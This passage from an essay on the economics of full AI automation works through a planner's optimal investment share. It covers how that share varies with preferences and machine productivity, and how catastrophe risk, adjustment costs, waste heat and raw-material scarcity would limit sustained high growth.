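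Suppose that the planner takes one unit out of consumption and puts it into a machine. The machine yields q a year and loses d to wear, so the return is q − d. Meanwhile, extra consumption loses value at the rate r because of impatience. If consumption is growing at the rate g, it also loses value at the rate ng, because people already have more. When the return is higher than the combined loss, the planner should invest more, and when it is lower the planner should invest less. The best plan makes them equal:

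q − d = r + ng

This gives a growth rate of g = (q − d − r)/n. By the growth equation, s = (g + d)/q, so the planner's investment share is

s = (q − r − d + nd)/(qn)

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, prove that saving approaches this share as automation becomes complete. With their values (q = 0.5, d = 0.1, r = 0.04 and n = 2), the share is the 56 per cent mentioned earlier. The table uses q = 0.8, d = 0.1 and r = 0.02.

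| n | Investment share | Growth rate per year | Initial consumption if output is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 98% | 0.68 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.34 | 45 |
| 4 | about 34% | 0.17 | about 66 |

The planner keeps the same share as long as q, d, r and n stay the same, so in this framework a high share can last for decades. Its level depends heavily on n. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites estimates of n from about 1 to 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists whose answers averaged 1.35. With n = 1.35, the planner would invest about 75 per cent. These values come from economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether they would hold for people whose consumption grew by a third or more every year.

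No one could carry out the plan in the top row. Consumption would fall at once from 87.5 to 2.5 and take more than five years to recover, and people would starve in the meantime. The formula allows this because it sets no minimum level of consumption. It also leaves out the changeover between industries, during which most of that sacrifice would be wasted.

If n is below about 0.97, the formula gives a share of more than 100 per cent. Extra consumption then loses value so slowly that the planner always gains by waiting longer, so there is no best plan. The lower end of the usual estimates of n is very close to 0.97.

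More productive machines would not necessarily raise the share. With n = 2 and r = 0.02, the planner invests 58 per cent of output when q is 0.5, 55 per cent when q is 0.8 and 52 per cent when q is 2. Better machines raise the return on investment, but they also make people richer in future, when extra consumption will be worth less. Replacing worn-out capital also takes a smaller part of output. For very large q, the share approaches 1/n.

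The formula also assumes that a machine costs the same however fast the economy is expanding. *GATE* (2025), a planner model of AI automation built by Epoch AI, makes fast expansion more expensive. If an economy adds a fraction x to its capital in a year, the cost per unit of existing capital is

x + ax²/2

where a is roughly the number of years in which the economy could double its capital without serious strain. If a is 1, an investment share of 55 per cent produces growth of 0.27 a year instead of 0.34. A share of 97.5 per cent produces 0.50 instead of 0.68. Very high shares lose the most, which is another reason to expect a sensible planner to stop well short of them.

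When Binder applies planner saving to his own estimates, the growth rate with emergency running falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.2 years. He offers this only as an illustration. He sees no clear way to choose r and n, and doubts the framework itself, so his transition model uses caps and fixed paths for consumption instead. The framework also models one isolated economy, so it leaves out competition that could push the share above what any planner would choose for people's benefit.

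### Reasons to invest less

New consumer goods could have the opposite effect. People might accept an unchanged standard of living when the shops sell familiar things, but might not once robots could build them a house or look after an elderly parent around the clock. Many people also lack things that already exist. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so three doublings would not be enough.

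New goods could also encourage saving, because people who expect much better things to be on sale in ten years have a reason to keep some of their money until then. Extra consumption would then lose value more slowly as people got richer, which means a lower n in the formula and a higher share. New goods therefore reduce saving mainly when people can already buy them.

Fear of catastrophe lowers the investment share more clearly. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a war or an AI disaster will destroy everything people have saved, the planner treats this as additional impatience, and r rises from 0.02 to 0.12. With q = 0.8, d = 0.1 and n = 2, the investment share falls from 55 to 49 per cent. A 30 per cent yearly risk would lower it to 36 per cent. Even then the planner would invest a much larger share than Americans do today, because machines so quickly produce output equal to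 their own value.

The same fear matters more when machines are less productive. With q = 0.3, a 10 per cent yearly risk lowers the share from 63 to 47 per cent and cuts growth from 9 to 4 per cent a year. An economy facing that risk would have about a one in eight chance of surviving twenty years. Owners who feared that a government would seize their machines would have a similar reason to spend more now.

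Doubts about whether AI can automate every task could lower investment before automation is complete. In one version of *GATE*, the planner considers several possible paths for automation that look identical at first. One leads to full automation, while the others level off with some tasks still left to people. The planner can tell them apart only by training larger AI systems and seeing what they can do. Until then, the risk that full automation never arrives leads the planner to invest less, or later.

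The best share could also change during the transition. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) calculates what share of output an economy at the technological frontier should invest in AI. If AI only speeds up research, the share falls over time because new ideas become harder to find. If AI only automates work, the share generally rises because the full benefits of automation take a long time to appear. With both effects, the share falls at first and rises in the long run. These results cover only AI investment, but they suggest that a constant share poorly describes the years before full automation.

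If automation also keeps improving technology, the planner may no longer be able to identify the best plan by adding up the value of all future consumption. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automation and capital accumulation together can make output infinite within a finite time, so the paper has to define an optimal choice more carefully. *GATE* avoids the problem by leaving out AI's effect on technology in general. Its documentation notes that a model of such growth would probably need limits on energy, heat and raw materials.

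### How many doublings are possible

Faster growth is less likely to last for decades. An economy that doubled every year would be about a million times larger after twenty years. At a continuous growth rate of 0.34 a year, it would be about 900 times larger, and at 0.17, about 30 times larger.

If energy use grew in step with output, waste heat would limit how many times output could double on Earth. Starting from about one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the figure given earlier, energy use would reach about four-fifths of that sunlight after twelve doublings and about 200 times that sunlight after twenty. Nuclear power could supply more energy than sunlight does, but nearly all of it would end up as heat, and the planet would become uninhabitable.

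Using energy more efficiently would postpone the limit, but not by much. A tenfold improvement allows just over three more doublings. Industry in space could expand further, but none of the estimates of q in this literature cover it.

Raw materials could slow growth much earlier. The average copper ore mined today contains about 0.5 per cent copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that miners would have to use ore containing about 0.37 per cent copper if the economy doubled, and about 0.15 per cent if it grew tenfold. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. This might not stop growth if aluminium replaced copper. Natural gas would start to run short when the economy was eight to ten times its present size.

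Binder tests what happens if mining and drilling need more capital for the same output. With emergency running and before construction delays, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 a year to 0.50 if extraction needs five times as much capital, 0.32 if it needs ten times as much, and 0.17 if it needs twenty times as much. Oil and gas account for most of the decline, and an economy running on solar or nuclear power would avoid much of it. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to growth. That seems reasonable for the first few doublings, but his estimates for individual metals and fuels stop at a tenfold economy, a little over three doublings from today, so they don't cover the tenth or twentieth doubling.

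When growth stops, most of the reason for a high investment share disappears. Setting g to zero in the growth equation gives

s = d/q

With q = 0.8 and d = 0.1, this is the same 12.5 per cent as in the earlier example, and people can consume the rest. An economy that reached a strict limit on energy or heat could end up this way, because additional machines would have nothing to run on and existing ones would be as productive as before.

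If scarcity lowered returns gradually instead, q would fall and upkeep would take a larger share. Korinek and Suh study an economy that needs some fixed resource, such as land or minerals, which always earns the same fraction of income. The planner stops expanding when the return on one more machine has fallen to r + d, just enough to cover impatience (r) and wear (d). The table applies their condition to an economy where q starts at 0.8, d = 0.1 and r = 0.02.

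| Fixed resource's share of income | Final output compared with the start | Final output per unit of capital | Share of output needed for upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 million times | 0.13 | 75% |
| 30% | about 36 times | 0.17 | 58% |
| 50% | about 3.3 times | 0.24 | 42% |

Such an economy could invest more than half of its output forever, but all of that investment would go to maintaining an enormous stock of machines. The top row shows how weak this kind of limit is when the resource earns only a tenth of income. Real limits would probably bind much sooner, because a resource that nothing can replace would earn a growing share of income as it became scarce.

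An automated economy could most easily sustain a high share that also produced growth for decades if its machines were not very productive. With q = 0.3, d = 0.1, r = 0.02 and n = 2, the planner invests 63 per cent of output and the economy grows by 9 per cent a year. After twenty years it has grown about sixfold, which is within the range of Binder's resource estimates. With q = 0.8 and the same preferences, the economy would grow sixfold in just over five years. If its energy use kept pace with output, it would approach the sunlight limit after about twenty-five years.
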